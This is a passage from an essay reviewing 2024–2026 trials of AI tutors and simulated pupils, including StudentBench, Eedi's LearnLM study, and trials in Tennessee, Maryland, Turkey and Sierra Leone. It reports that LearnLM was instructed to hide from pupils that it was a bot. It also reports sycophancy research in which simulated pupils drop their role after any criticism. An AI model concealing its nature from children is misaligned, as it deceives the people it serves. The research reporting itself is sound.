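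AI models judge how hard a question is for pupils more accurately when they simulate a class than when they are asked for an estimate. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, used 631 maths questions from a national US assessment of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. When they asked models what percentage of pupils would get each question right, the correlations with the true figures were close to zero. They then had each model answer every question as 300 different pupils, using the assessment's own descriptions of four levels of attainment. With three of Google's Gemma models combined, the correlations rose to between 0.75 and 0.82, depending on the grade.

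Models that were better at maths were often worse at simulating pupils. Gemma 2 9B answered 72% of the questions correctly when it wasn't playing a pupil, and its simulated classes had correlations of 0.61 to 0.74 with real results. Qwen2.5 32B answered 93% correctly, but its correlations were 0.51 to 0.62. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that a model has to find the problems difficult itself to simulate a struggling pupil. But Llama 3 8B was weaker at maths than Qwen and its simulated classes correlated even less with real results, so a model's family matters as well as its mathematical ability.

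Real pupils' answers can also improve the predictions. *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026) describes a system that learned from such answers, using features of each question that a language model had identified. Its difficulty estimates for questions it had not seen had a correlation of 0.78 with the true values. This fits the view that AI lacks data about learners more than it lacks an evolved ability to understand them.

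### Can models imitate a pupil who is wrong?

Knowing how pupils will get a question wrong is more useful to a tutor than knowing that the question is hard, but the simulated classes predicted pupils' errors poorly. Acquaye and colleagues found that the most common wrong answer among simulated pupils matched the most common one among real pupils on only 31% to 47% of the questions, depending on the model. Picking a wrong option at random would match 25% to 33% of the time, since each question had four or five options.

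Strong models also have trouble imitating weak students. Li and colleagues told their 21 models to answer as a weak student would, and accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on the SAT maths questions fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the medical exam. The researchers deliberately gave little description of a weak student and didn't show the models any real pupils' mistakes, so better instructions might have helped.

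Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether a simulated pupil responds to teaching as a real one might. Suppose a pupil says that 82 − 25 = 63, because in each column she takes the smaller digit from the larger. An explanation of borrowing should help her. A comment about some other misconception shouldn't, and being told only that she is wrong gives her little to work with. The researchers measured how often the simulated pupil switched to the correct answer after each kind of feedback, and combined the results:

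score = T − (M + G)/2

A simulated pupil's score is T minus the average of M and G. T is the share of answers corrected after feedback on the right misconception, M the share after feedback on a different one, and G the share after being told only that the answer is wrong. A pupil who always corrected her answers after feedback on the right misconception, and never after the other two kinds, would score 1. On a set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B had T = 0.91, M = 0.89 and G = 0.73, so it scored 0.91 − 0.81 = 0.10. The other models, which ranged from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, also scored close to zero. They seemed to treat any criticism as a signal to stop playing the pupil and solve the problem.

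A real pupil sometimes finds her own mistake when told to try again, so a perfect score isn't quite the right target. The researchers also gave the models only the wrong answer, not the misconception behind it. But the results are a serious problem for anyone who tests AI tutors on simulated pupils. If the pupil recovers whatever the tutor says, a tutor that misdiagnoses every mistake will look successful. Ai2, whose benchmark uses a simulated pupil, says its scores measure the tutor's behaviour and not learning.

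Training can reduce the problem. Do and colleagues raised the score by as much as 0.56 by training models on examples of pupils who changed their answers only after relevant feedback. Such training may have a drawback, though. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on pupils' dialogue made models worse at facts and reasoning. A developer could work around this by using one model as the pupil and another as the tutor.

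### Can models choose examples to fit a misconception?

A tutor who has diagnosed a misconception still has to decide what to show the pupil. If a pupil adds numerators and denominators separately, 1/2 + 1/2 is a good example, because his rule gives 2/4 and he can see that two halves do not make a half. Another pupil might make this mistake only when the denominators differ. She already gets 1/2 + 1/2 right, so 1/2 + 1/4 is a better example for her. The faulty rule gives 2/6, which is less than the half she started with.

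Ross and Andreas (2024), in *Toward In-Context Teaching*, used simulated students to test language models on this kind of adaptation. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), a later paper on modelling pupils' errors, reports that the language models could infer a student's misconception and adapt to it better than simple methods could, but did worse than a method that explicitly represented the possible misconceptions. That method resembles the teachers in the formal models, who keep a list of what the pupil might believe. The 2024 result doesn't show how well the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

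The explicit method also requires a list of misconceptions. Researchers have been compiling such lists for school arithmetic for decades, but none exists for a new proof. Developers might try using a weaker model in place of the reader, since weaker models were often better at simulating struggling pupils. They would need to check it against real mathematicians first, because even on school questions the simulated pupils seldom made the same mistakes as real ones.

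## Trials that set AI tutors against human teaching

The most direct test of premise 3 is to assign pupils at random to AI or human tutors and compare how much they learn. In *StudentBench* (September 2026), Curtis Northcutt and colleagues at the company Handshake AI did this with 2,383 adults, most aged 18 to 24. The subject was the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam with Quantitative and Verbal sections.

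### One hour of tutoring

Each student first took a 27-question test under exam timing and spent about five minutes going over their mistakes. For the next hour, the student worked with an AI tutor or a human tutor, or watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE. The student then took a second test of 27 different questions without help. Some students took the two tests in the opposite order, so that an easier second test would not look like learning. Former exam writers helped create new questions, because old ones might have been in the AI models' training data.

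Each section had nine human tutors, who had either written GRE questions professionally or tutored for at least five years. They taught by live video call. Each section also had 13 AI tutors, ranging from Gemma 4 31B, which is small and cheap, to expensive models such as GPT-5.5 Pro. The AI tutors taught by typed chat, and their fairly simple instructions left them to decide what to teach and to write their own practice problems. Both human and AI tutors saw the student's mistakes on the first test, but neither saw the second test.

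After adjustment for starting scores, students with a human tutor gained 14.9 percentage points. Average gains for the 12 AI tutors that taught both sections ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points. Students who watched the videos also gained 7.8 points, presumably because they had just practised the format and studied their mistakes, so about half of the gain in the tutored groups would have happened without tutoring. Compared with the videos, AI tutoring added 6.15 points (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and two more correct answers out of 27, and human tutoring added 7.04 points.

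### Equivalence testing

An ordinary statistical test checks whether a difference is distinguishable from zero. If it isn't, the two groups may be alike, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. A trial with six pupils would fail to show a clear difference between almost any two tutors.

Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof by presuming that an important difference exists until the data rule it out. Researchers choose the smallest difference they would consider important and use it to set bounds in both directions. They then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within those bounds. A small, noisy trial produces an interval too wide to fit, so it fails to show equivalence.

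*StudentBench* set the bounds at a quarter of a standard deviation of the learning gains, or about 4 points. The differences below are the learning gain with AI tutors minus the gain with human tutors.

| Section | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Bounds | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.58 | −2.18 to 1.03 | ±4.09 | Yes |
| Quantitative | 0.88 | −1.80 to 3.56 | ±4.14 | Yes |
| Verbal | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 | ±3.89 | No |

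The Verbal interval extends beyond the lower bound, so the researchers could not establish equivalence in Verbal. The interval also lies entirely below zero, which is some evidence that the human tutors taught it better. A direct test of whether the human advantage was larger in Verbal than in Quantitative was inconclusive.

"Equivalent" is a loose term here, because the bounds allow a difference of 4 points when a human tutor adds only 7. An AI tutor that added 3 points, less than half as much, would fall just inside them. Northcutt and colleagues note that other researchers have used similar bounds in studies of reading and of medical treatment. The measured interval is a better guide to how the tutors compare. At its lower end, an AI tutor would add about 70% of what a human tutor adds, and at its upper end, slightly more than a human tutor.

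### How far to trust the interval

The AI result comes from 2,139 sessions and the human result from only 140. Those 140 are also less informative than they look because they involved so few tutors. If one tutor is exceptionally good, all of her students will tend to do well, so twenty of her students are weaker evidence about human tutors in general than twenty students who each had a different tutor.

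Sessions with the same tutor may not be independent, so statisticians group them when estimating uncertainty. Some students took both sections, which linked different tutors' groups. The 140 sessions therefore formed only seven clusters, one of which contained 102 sessions. This left 1.59 effective degrees of freedom, a measure of the independent information available for estimating the uncertainty, which is too little to estimate it reliably.

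When Northcutt and colleagues removed the 86 students who took both sections, the degrees of freedom rose to 7.44 and the interval was −1.62 to 1.52, well inside the bounds. Leaving out each human tutor in turn did not change the conclusion either. But a cruder check, which grouped students by tutor and ignored their starting scores, did not establish equivalence in either section.

That last check probably matters less, because the human-tutored students happened to start about five points lower, which gave them more room to improve. Test order was also uneven among the human-tutored Verbal students, with 57 taking the tests in one order and 22 in the other. The main analysis adjusts for both imbalances. It seems reasonable to conclude that these AI tutors were not far behind these human tutors on average, but not to rely on the exact ends of the interval.

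The choice of which sessions to count could also have biased the result. The researchers excluded 186 AI sessions, mainly because the student took too little part, for example by sending fewer than three messages. Removing students who ignored the AI tutors could have made the tutors look more effective. But when the researchers restored nearly all of these sessions, the difference moved slightly in the AI tutors' favour, from −0.58 to −0.43.

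The students had also volunteered for the study and received $50 for completing a session, however well they did. In ordinary schools, where pupils are not paid to take part, many hardly use the AI tutors they are given. Handshake AI funded the study and employed researchers who worked on it, but it has released the data and code, so others can redo the analysis.

### Thirteen tutors and their costs

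The main result averages over all the AI tutors, so it could hide some bad ones. A test for differences among the 12 that taught both sections found none, but each had only about 160 students, so the test could have missed modest differences. When the researchers compared each of the 12 separately with the human tutors, six passed the equivalence test. They did not correct for running so many tests, so one or two of the six may have passed by chance.

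The cheapest tutor to pass was Gemma 4 31B. Its adjusted gain was 1.09 points below the human tutors', and the interval, −3.93 to 1.75, fell just inside the bounds. An hour with it cost about 7 cents in computing, compared with $75 for a human tutor. Northcutt and colleagues divide each cost by the average gain, which gives half a cent per percentage point for Gemma and $4.81 for a human tutor, a ratio of 918.

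The $75 is an advertised price from a tutoring company, and the 7 cents leaves out the cost of building and running the website. The calculation also credits both kinds of tutor with the points students gained from watching unrelated videos. Subtracting those points gives a ratio of roughly 840, so the correction hardly matters. Even GPT-5.5 Pro, the most expensive AI tutor, cost $21 a session.

### Did the students learn from the teaching?

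Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had no group that spent the hour on GRE problems without tutoring. Some of the 6 points that AI tutoring added could therefore have come from practice. In the Quantitative section, students who got ten more practice problems right on the first attempt tended to gain 5.6 points more, after allowing for their starting scores. Practice may not have caused the larger gain, since quick learners would also get more problems right.

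The AI tutors also seem to have started students on problems sooner. An automatic search of the transcripts found that tutors asked students to try a problem early on in 10% of human sessions, compared with 59% to 98% for the AI tutors. The search looked for particular wordings and might work differently on speech than on typed text. If practice accounts for much of the gain, the trial is weaker evidence that AI can adjust its teaching to what a learner believes.

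The comparison of typed chat with live video has a similar problem, because the trial can't separate the effect of the tutor from that of the medium. A human tutor on a call can share a screen and hear a student hesitate, while a student using chat can reread an explanation as often as she likes.

*StudentBench* also supports the earlier doubts about judging tutors by expert ratings. The 51 experts who compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems clearly preferred some models, especially Anthropic's Opus models, but some models they rated poorly produced gains similar to a human tutor's. GPT-5.4 mini's students disputed the marking of about 11% of the Quantitative practice problems they answered, the highest rate for any AI tutor, but still gained 13.0 points. The researchers suspect its speed helped. It replied in about 2 seconds, compared with 31 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and faster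 tutors had livelier conversations.

### A tutor behind the tutor

Children may be harder to teach than paid adults. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and the maths platform Eedi, describes a trial that compared AI with human tutors in five British schools. The trial covered seven weeks of lessons with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, and the AI tutor was LearnLM, Google's tutoring model.

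The pupils answered multiple-choice questions on Eedi's platform. When pupils in the first group got the opening question of a unit wrong, they saw a hint written in advance for that mistake. Pupils in the second group were instead connected to a tutor by text chat. The tutor was either a human or LearnLM, chosen at random, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each message LearnLM drafted.

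| Help after a wrong answer | Same question right on second try | First question of next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of learning, because the pupil answered a new question without help. On that measure, LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better. That is promising, but it comes from about 700 tutoring sessions with 74 pupils and concerns one question answered later the same day.

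The supervisors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged or with one or two characters altered, often to remove an emoji. They found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts and nothing harmful. When they stepped in, 44% of their changes were to the pace of the conversation. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had found the answer, which frustrated pupils. One tutor said they typically replied that they knew what they were doing and asked to go.

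The trial compared a qualified teacher working alone with a qualified teacher supervising an AI, so it can't show how well the AI would have done alone. *Research Notes*, from the Stanford University education research group SCALE, nevertheless concludes from the trial that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own".

A high approval rate for single messages does not justify that conclusion. The supervisors left 74.4% of drafts unchanged. If their changes fell at random, a conversation of eight messages would go through unchanged only about 9% of the time (0.744⁸ ≈ 0.09). The changes probably clustered in certain conversations, so the true figure may be higher, but those would be the conversations in which a pupil was losing patience and most needed a person. A busy tutor may also have approved messages that were acceptable but not what she would have written herself.

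The AI's benefit may have been larger than the trial measured. The same people taught alone and supervised LearnLM, and several said they had learned new ways of asking questions from it. If they used these when teaching alone, the two kinds of session would have become more alike.

Eedi also did much of LearnLM's work of finding out what the pupil believed. Each wrong option in Eedi's questions corresponds to a known misconception, and the platform gave LearnLM an explanation of the one behind the pupil's answer.

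The pupils did not know when they were talking to an AI. They had agreed to take part knowing that tutors might use one, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of session, and LearnLM had instructions not to reveal that it was a bot. The trial therefore can't show how pupils respond to a teacher they know to be a machine.

The arrangement worked as oversight because the supervisors already knew the mathematics. If a draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, they could see the error at once and correct it to 3. Nobody could supervise lessons on a new discovery this way without first learning it.

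### The larger Eedi trial

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial in spring 2026, with 1,525 pupils in ten schools over 12 weeks, according to Eedi's *Launched*. Each pupil stays in one group throughout, so the trial can measure effects that build up over a term. The first trial could not do this because pupils switched between kinds of tutor. The main outcome is also more independent, since it is a standard maths test from another company.

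Two of the trial's four groups have an AI tutor, and the others have a human tutor or ready-made materials. Both versions of the AI tutor receive the question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception, and one also receives the pupil's past results and earlier misconceptions, according to the trial's public registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026). Comparing the two versions can therefore test directly whether a richer learner model makes an AI a better teacher.

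With the 1,200 pupils in the original plan, the researchers expected a 99% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two AI versions, and a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. A human tutor reviews every message in both AI groups, so even this trial won't measure what the AI can do alone. Eedi expected to share the results in summer 2026 but does not appear to have published them yet.

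### A physics class at Harvard

AI did best in a comparison with classroom teaching. Greg Kestin and colleagues, in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), studied 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. For one lesson, half the students used an AI tutor at home while the others attended a class, and the two halves swapped for the next lesson. In the classes, students worked on problems in groups with help from instructors. This method, called active learning, usually teaches more than a lecture.

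Students learned more than twice as much from the AI tutor as in class, judging by the median gain on tests before and after each lesson. They also typically spent less time with the tutor, about 49 minutes instead of an hour.

Some of this advantage may come from students working individually. A student with any tutor, human or AI, can go at her own pace and ask about whatever confuses her, while an instructor with a full room can't wait for everyone. The trial shows that a well-designed AI tutor can beat a good class, but not how it would compare with a physicist teaching one student.

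The design also drew heavily on the instructors' expertise. They chose the sequence of problems and, because the tutor's model, GPT-4, could not reliably solve them, wrote step-by-step solutions for it to follow. They told it to keep its replies short and reveal only one step at a time. The strongest models of late 2026 would not need the solutions for a first physics course, but they might still benefit from an experienced teacher's knowledge of where students get stuck.

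*StudentBench* gives conflicting evidence on whether such detailed guidance helps. In an early pilot, students gained 14.3 points with simple prompts and 8.9 with detailed ones. Two later models did about 4 points better with detailed prompts, after adjustment. None of these differences was statistically clear, and the students in the later comparison took part at different times. But at least for the GRE, AI tutors produced substantial gains without much expert guidance.

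### A trial that favoured the teachers

In December 2026, the University of Cambridge announced a study with contrasting results. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes AI maths teaching as fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one teaching by a person.

A Xinhua news agency report on the Chinese website 东方财富网, *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), describes a trial at one English college. Researchers randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 to an AI tutor made by the non-profit Khan Academy, a one-to-one teacher, or a web search engine with its AI features switched off. The students worked on hard maths problems in two 20-minute rounds. Both the AI tutor and the teachers gave hints rather than answers. The AI may have helped students to keep trying, but the teachers did more to help them master difficult problems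 and to reduce their stress. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) emphasises that the AI tool had difficulty giving high-quality feedback.

This is a fairer test of AI working alone than the Eedi trial, because no teacher corrected the AI's messages. With answers from 149 students across three groups, it is also much smaller than *StudentBench*. If the groups were about equal, each had around 50 students, and a trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation.

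Both results can be right. The Cambridge students were younger and the problems were hard, so the right hint at the right moment may have mattered more than it does in GRE practice. The Cambridge study also tested one company's product, while *StudentBench* covered models from several developers. It is still a reason not to assume that any AI tutor will match any teacher.

More trials will help settle this, and their number is growing quickly. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies that could identify cause and effect, up from 20 in a review eight months earlier. It covers work published up to June 2026, so it doesn't include the GRE and Cambridge trials, which were published later.

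### How much of premise 3 survives

Premise 3 is that AI will do science well before it teaches well. If teaching depended on evolved abilities that machines lack, the lack should be clearer in one-to-one tutoring than almost anywhere else, because the tutor has to respond to a particular person minute by minute. It is hard to find a large deficit when AI tutors teach established material to willing adults or to pupils with a human supervisor. The Cambridge study suggests that a deficit remains for harder problems, at least with one product. Human tutors probably also kept a modest lead in Verbal reasoning.

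Someone who believes teaching humans is especially hard for AI could object that the human tutors in these trials were easy to match. An hour of their tutoring raised pupils' scores by only about two correct answers out of 27, so an AI tutor could not fall far behind. An excellent teacher might do better than an AI over a year, as she got to know a pupil and learned to notice when he had stopped trying. The trials so far are too short to test this. They also measured learning on the same day, so human and AI teaching could still differ in how much pupils remember a month later.

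The material was also very familiar. GRE maths goes no further than a second high-school algebra course, and many books explain it. Success in teaching it is therefore little evidence of how well AI can teach new discoveries.

For oversight, the similarity between the AI tutors' results may matter more than their average. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.5 Pro differ greatly in price, but the trial found no clear difference between their students' gains. An hour of algebra may be too easy to show which model teaches better. But if more capable models discover more without teaching any better, the gap between what they can discover and what they can explain will grow with each generation, even though today's AI tutors do about as well as people.

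## Trials of AI tutors in ordinary schools and universities

In *StudentBench* and the other trials that compared AI with human teaching, researchers set how long students spent learning. Schools and universities more often give students access to an AI tutor and let them decide how much to use it. The result of a trial then depends on how students use the tutor as well as how well it teaches.

If access makes no difference to students who ignore the tutor, the two combine like this:

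effect of access = share of students who use the tutor × average effect on those students

Suppose a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.4 SD, a large effect, but only 15% of students use it. The average score rises by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 SD. A much weaker tutor that adds 0.06 SD for every student would produce the same average. So if giving students access to a tutor has a small average effect, we can't tell from that alone whether the tutor taught badly or few students used it.

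### Two years of remedial maths in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) describe what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools. It ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where pupils who are behind in maths attend a daily small-group session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with maths exercises and videos, with help from its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades continued with their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and practice software without an AI tutor.

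Khanmigo gives hints and questions instead of answers. For most of the trial, pupils opened it by clicking an icon next to the exercise.

The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD per school year, and by 0.08 SD in the second year, when pupils practised more. Human tutoring programmes raise scores by about 0.3 SD on average, but intensive ones often cost several thousand dollars per pupil per year, compared with about $15 for this one.

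In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, wants to "anchor on" a larger figure of 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of taking part for a full year. Pupils in the chosen grades spent only 61% of the second year's terms in the remedial sessions, partly because some improved enough to leave. Dividing the second-year effect by this share gives 0.084/0.61 ≈ 0.14. This is a reasonable estimate for a pupil who stayed all year, but it covers the whole programme, including the practice, so it doesn't show what the AI tutor added.

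Practice alone could explain the gains, so the tutor may have added very little. In an earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, Eames and colleagues estimated that an hour of practice raised scores by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The figure for the Tennessee trial was between the two, at 0.0072 SD. But this compares two different studies, and many of the Tennessee control pupils also used practice software, so Oreopoulos and Low can't rule out some contribution from the tutor.

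One likely reason is that pupils rarely talked to Khanmigo. In the second year, 96% sent it at least one message, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of their practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The researchers also sorted the messages by type, and the examples are their paraphrases.

| Type of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
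| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal effort, or a request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% | a request for an essay on the history of pizza |

The short answers aren't necessarily a bad sign, because they are normal when a tutor asks questions. But pupils seldom raised a difficulty of their own. When Khan Academy made the tutor open by default in January 2026, pupils were no more likely to send it a message, so having to click to open it doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

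Younger children used an AI literacy tutor even less. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a study in two school districts with many poor families. The children were supposed to have two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Robinson, one of the researchers, told Chalkbeat that the children had used the tutor far too little to show whether it could help.

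### Adding an AI tutor to the same exercises

A second experiment in Hamilton County tested the effect of an AI tutor separately from the effect of practice. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) had more than 6,000 pupils use a practice website called NUMI in one maths lesson, and randomly assigned them a version with or without an AI tutor. The tutor avoided giving answers, and the designers added various prompts to get pupils to use it.

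The researchers also randomly assigned some pupils to a mastery rule, which required them to watch part of a video and then answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Under this rule, a pupil gains little by getting the AI to solve one question, because she still has to solve the next ones.

Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and completed about one question fewer in the first exercise. But after a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right, especially under the mastery rule. A test a week later gave some evidence that this help lasted. Among pupils under the mastery rule, those with the AI scored about three percentage points higher on the question that matched their first exercise. This gain was only marginally significant, but it was about as large as the benefit of practising the topic at all. On the equivalent question from a topic they hadn't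 practised, the two groups scored essentially the same.

This is better evidence about the AI's teaching than the two-year trial, because the two groups differed only in whether they had the tutor. It suggests that an AI tutor can help a pupil recover from a mistake if she uses it, though one lesson can't show how much difference this would make over a year.

### Better practice, worse exams

An AI that pupils use eagerly can still leave them worse off. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high-school maths students in Turkey. One group practised without AI, a second had unrestricted access to GPT-4, and a third had a version that guided them as a tutor would. All three then took an exam without AI.

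| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 with tutoring restrictions | 127% higher | about the same |

If the students without AI had averaged 50 marks on the exam, those who practised with unrestricted GPT-4 would have averaged about 41. Anyone who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both versions were excellent tutors. The students with unrestricted access apparently let the AI do work they would have learned from doing themselves.

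The restricted version prevented the harm but produced no clear learning gain, even though practice scores more than doubled. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that students may have lost interest once they realised the AI wouldn't give them the answers. This makes AI tutors hard to design, because students may avoid thinking if the AI gives them answers and ignore it if it doesn't.

Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung later found that giving students a personalised sequence of problems improved their results without changing how much the AI tutor revealed. Two groups had the same tutor, and the group that also received the personalised sequence scored about 0.15 SD higher on the final exam, according to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*. Choosing the right next problem requires some model of what the learner can do, so the result is evidence that a better learner model improves teaching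 even when the conversation stays the same.

### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

The most worrying result comes from the University of Maryland, which built a study assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested it before deciding whether to offer it across the university. The assistant answered students' questions using the course's own materials. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose half of the 30 to add the assistant to their classes.

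In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker. Students' recorded participation in online coursework, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to go to university.

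The students' requests suggest that they wanted quick help. Liu and colleagues found that 73.8% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Compared with classmates who didn't use the assistant, users were also more likely to say they asked their instructor fewer questions. The assistant may have replaced the effort that students learn from, but these findings don't establish that it did.

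Education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, thinks the data don't support that conclusion. Bartanen points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had just one session. The assistant also did little tutoring, since it gave direct answers by default and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students instead.

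Such a large effect is hard to believe given how little students used the assistant. If it harmed only the 15% of students who used it, it must have lowered their grades by about 0.37/0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD each. That would move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, and many of these students had opened the assistant only once.

The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* makes this explanation even less likely, because it reports lower grades even among students who had access to the assistant but didn't use it. The assistant's answers can't have harmed those students directly. Perhaps instructors taught differently once they had the assistant, or its presence encouraged students to use other AI tools. Each group had only 15 instructors, so a few who marked strictly or set less work online could also have changed the average considerably.

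Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, who asked for the study and co-wrote the paper, told Inside Higher Ed, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has held off on a wider release. The trial is good evidence that most students may ignore an AI tutor when it isn't built into the course, but much weaker evidence that using one lowers grades.

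### When teachers set the work

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, published a study with more encouraging results in the same month (described in Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). About 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a maths website where an AI tutor can type, talk and draw on a shared whiteboard. Teachers chose the problems and which pupils should do them.

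Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. These groups were not random, so the regular users may simply have been more motivated. The amount of use is more informative. Half the pupils reached two problems a week, although only 6% used the site for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for educational software. Liu suspects that pupils liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. It may also have mattered that their real teacher had set the problems.

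Pupils in Sierra Leone used their AI tutor far more. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026), Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind describes a randomised trial of Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini, with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools. He reports that pupils with Guided Learning gained 0.258 SD more in maths than the control group over eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, led discussions and moved around the room while pupils worked with the AI in pairs. In these conditions, 69% of pupils met the usage target.

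Google equates the eight-week gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress. The figure is so high because the comparison implies that a typical pupil gains only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD in a year. The effect is close to the average for human tutoring programmes. Part of it may come from changes in how the teachers taught, since many said they had moved from lecturing to helping pupils as they worked, and some found new ways to explain topics such as fractions.

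The pupils also asked for solutions less often over time, in 25% of their questions in the first week and 10% in the last. Gemini gave direct solutions in 2% of its messages, so pupils may have learned that asking for them was pointless. But they kept using the tutor, unlike the pupils in Tennessee.

In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already stronger in maths gained most. In Tennessee, the researchers found no clear differences between groups of pupils, though their estimates were imprecise. If the Sierra Leone pattern is common, AI tutors will be least helpful to the people who understand the material least.

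Oreopoulos and Low mention a similar success in Ghana, where Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp. Pupils who had two sessions a week in school gained about 0.36 SD. Pupils in both countries used the AI during school time, but the Tennessee pupils did too, so scheduling sessions in school doesn't guarantee a large effect.

### How typical these trials are

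Stanford SCALE's review, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, covers 52 causal studies, but not all of them tested tutors, since the review also includes general-purpose chatbots and automated feedback. In November 2026 they added five studies of AI for students in American schools. The previous edition had none, and they warn against generalising from the five to American schools as a whole. The Tennessee and Maryland papers appeared too late to be included.

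Those two trials nevertheless fit the Stanford group's other findings. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* reports that many students don't engage with AI tutors, and that adding human oversight increases engagement but not achievement. The Turkish result is also fairly typical. SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that students often produce better work with AI, but that the improvement tends to disappear or reverse when they lose access to it. The Sierra Leone trial is more unusual because it combined high use with a substantial gain.

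### Weak teaching, absent people or easy answers?

Poor explanations are probably not the main reason for the disappointing results. In the NUMI experiment, AI help after a mistake improved pupils' next attempts, and in the Tennessee trial, pupils usually didn't ask for an explanation.

But a good human tutor also notices when a pupil has stopped trying, and starts the conversation herself. According to Oreopoulos and Low, Khan Academy's leaders have acknowledged that pupils often had trouble formulating questions for Khanmigo. A tutor that waits for questions from pupils who don't know what to ask is teaching poorly in one important respect. This only weakly supports premise 3, that AI will do science well before it teaches well, because the fault lies partly in the product's design. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to join in during practice without waiting for pupils to ask.

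Another possibility is that pupils make an effort for people that they won't make for software. A teacher can use ostensive cues such as eye contact, and many pupils care what she thinks of them. Khan told Chalkbeat that the Tennessee results had highlighted "how much motivation matters". Oreopoulos and Low suggest that human attention may be the key ingredient. They also cite a trial by Wang and colleagues in which the AI advised human tutors instead of talking to pupils. The share of pupils who mastered a topic rose by four percentage points, and pupils of the least experienced tutors benefited most.

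But the presence of an adult can't be the whole answer, because the Tennessee pupils worked in small groups led by a teacher or specialist and still mostly ignored the AI. They did practise for about half an hour a week, far more than most people do when Khan Academy is optional. The sessions required them to practise but not to discuss their mistakes, so accountability may have increased only the activity that adults expected. In the literacy study, children used the AI more when human tutors were assigned to encourage them, but their use started from such a low level that their reading did not measurably improve. None of these trials separates the effect of a person's attention from the effects of scheduled time and well-chosen tasks.

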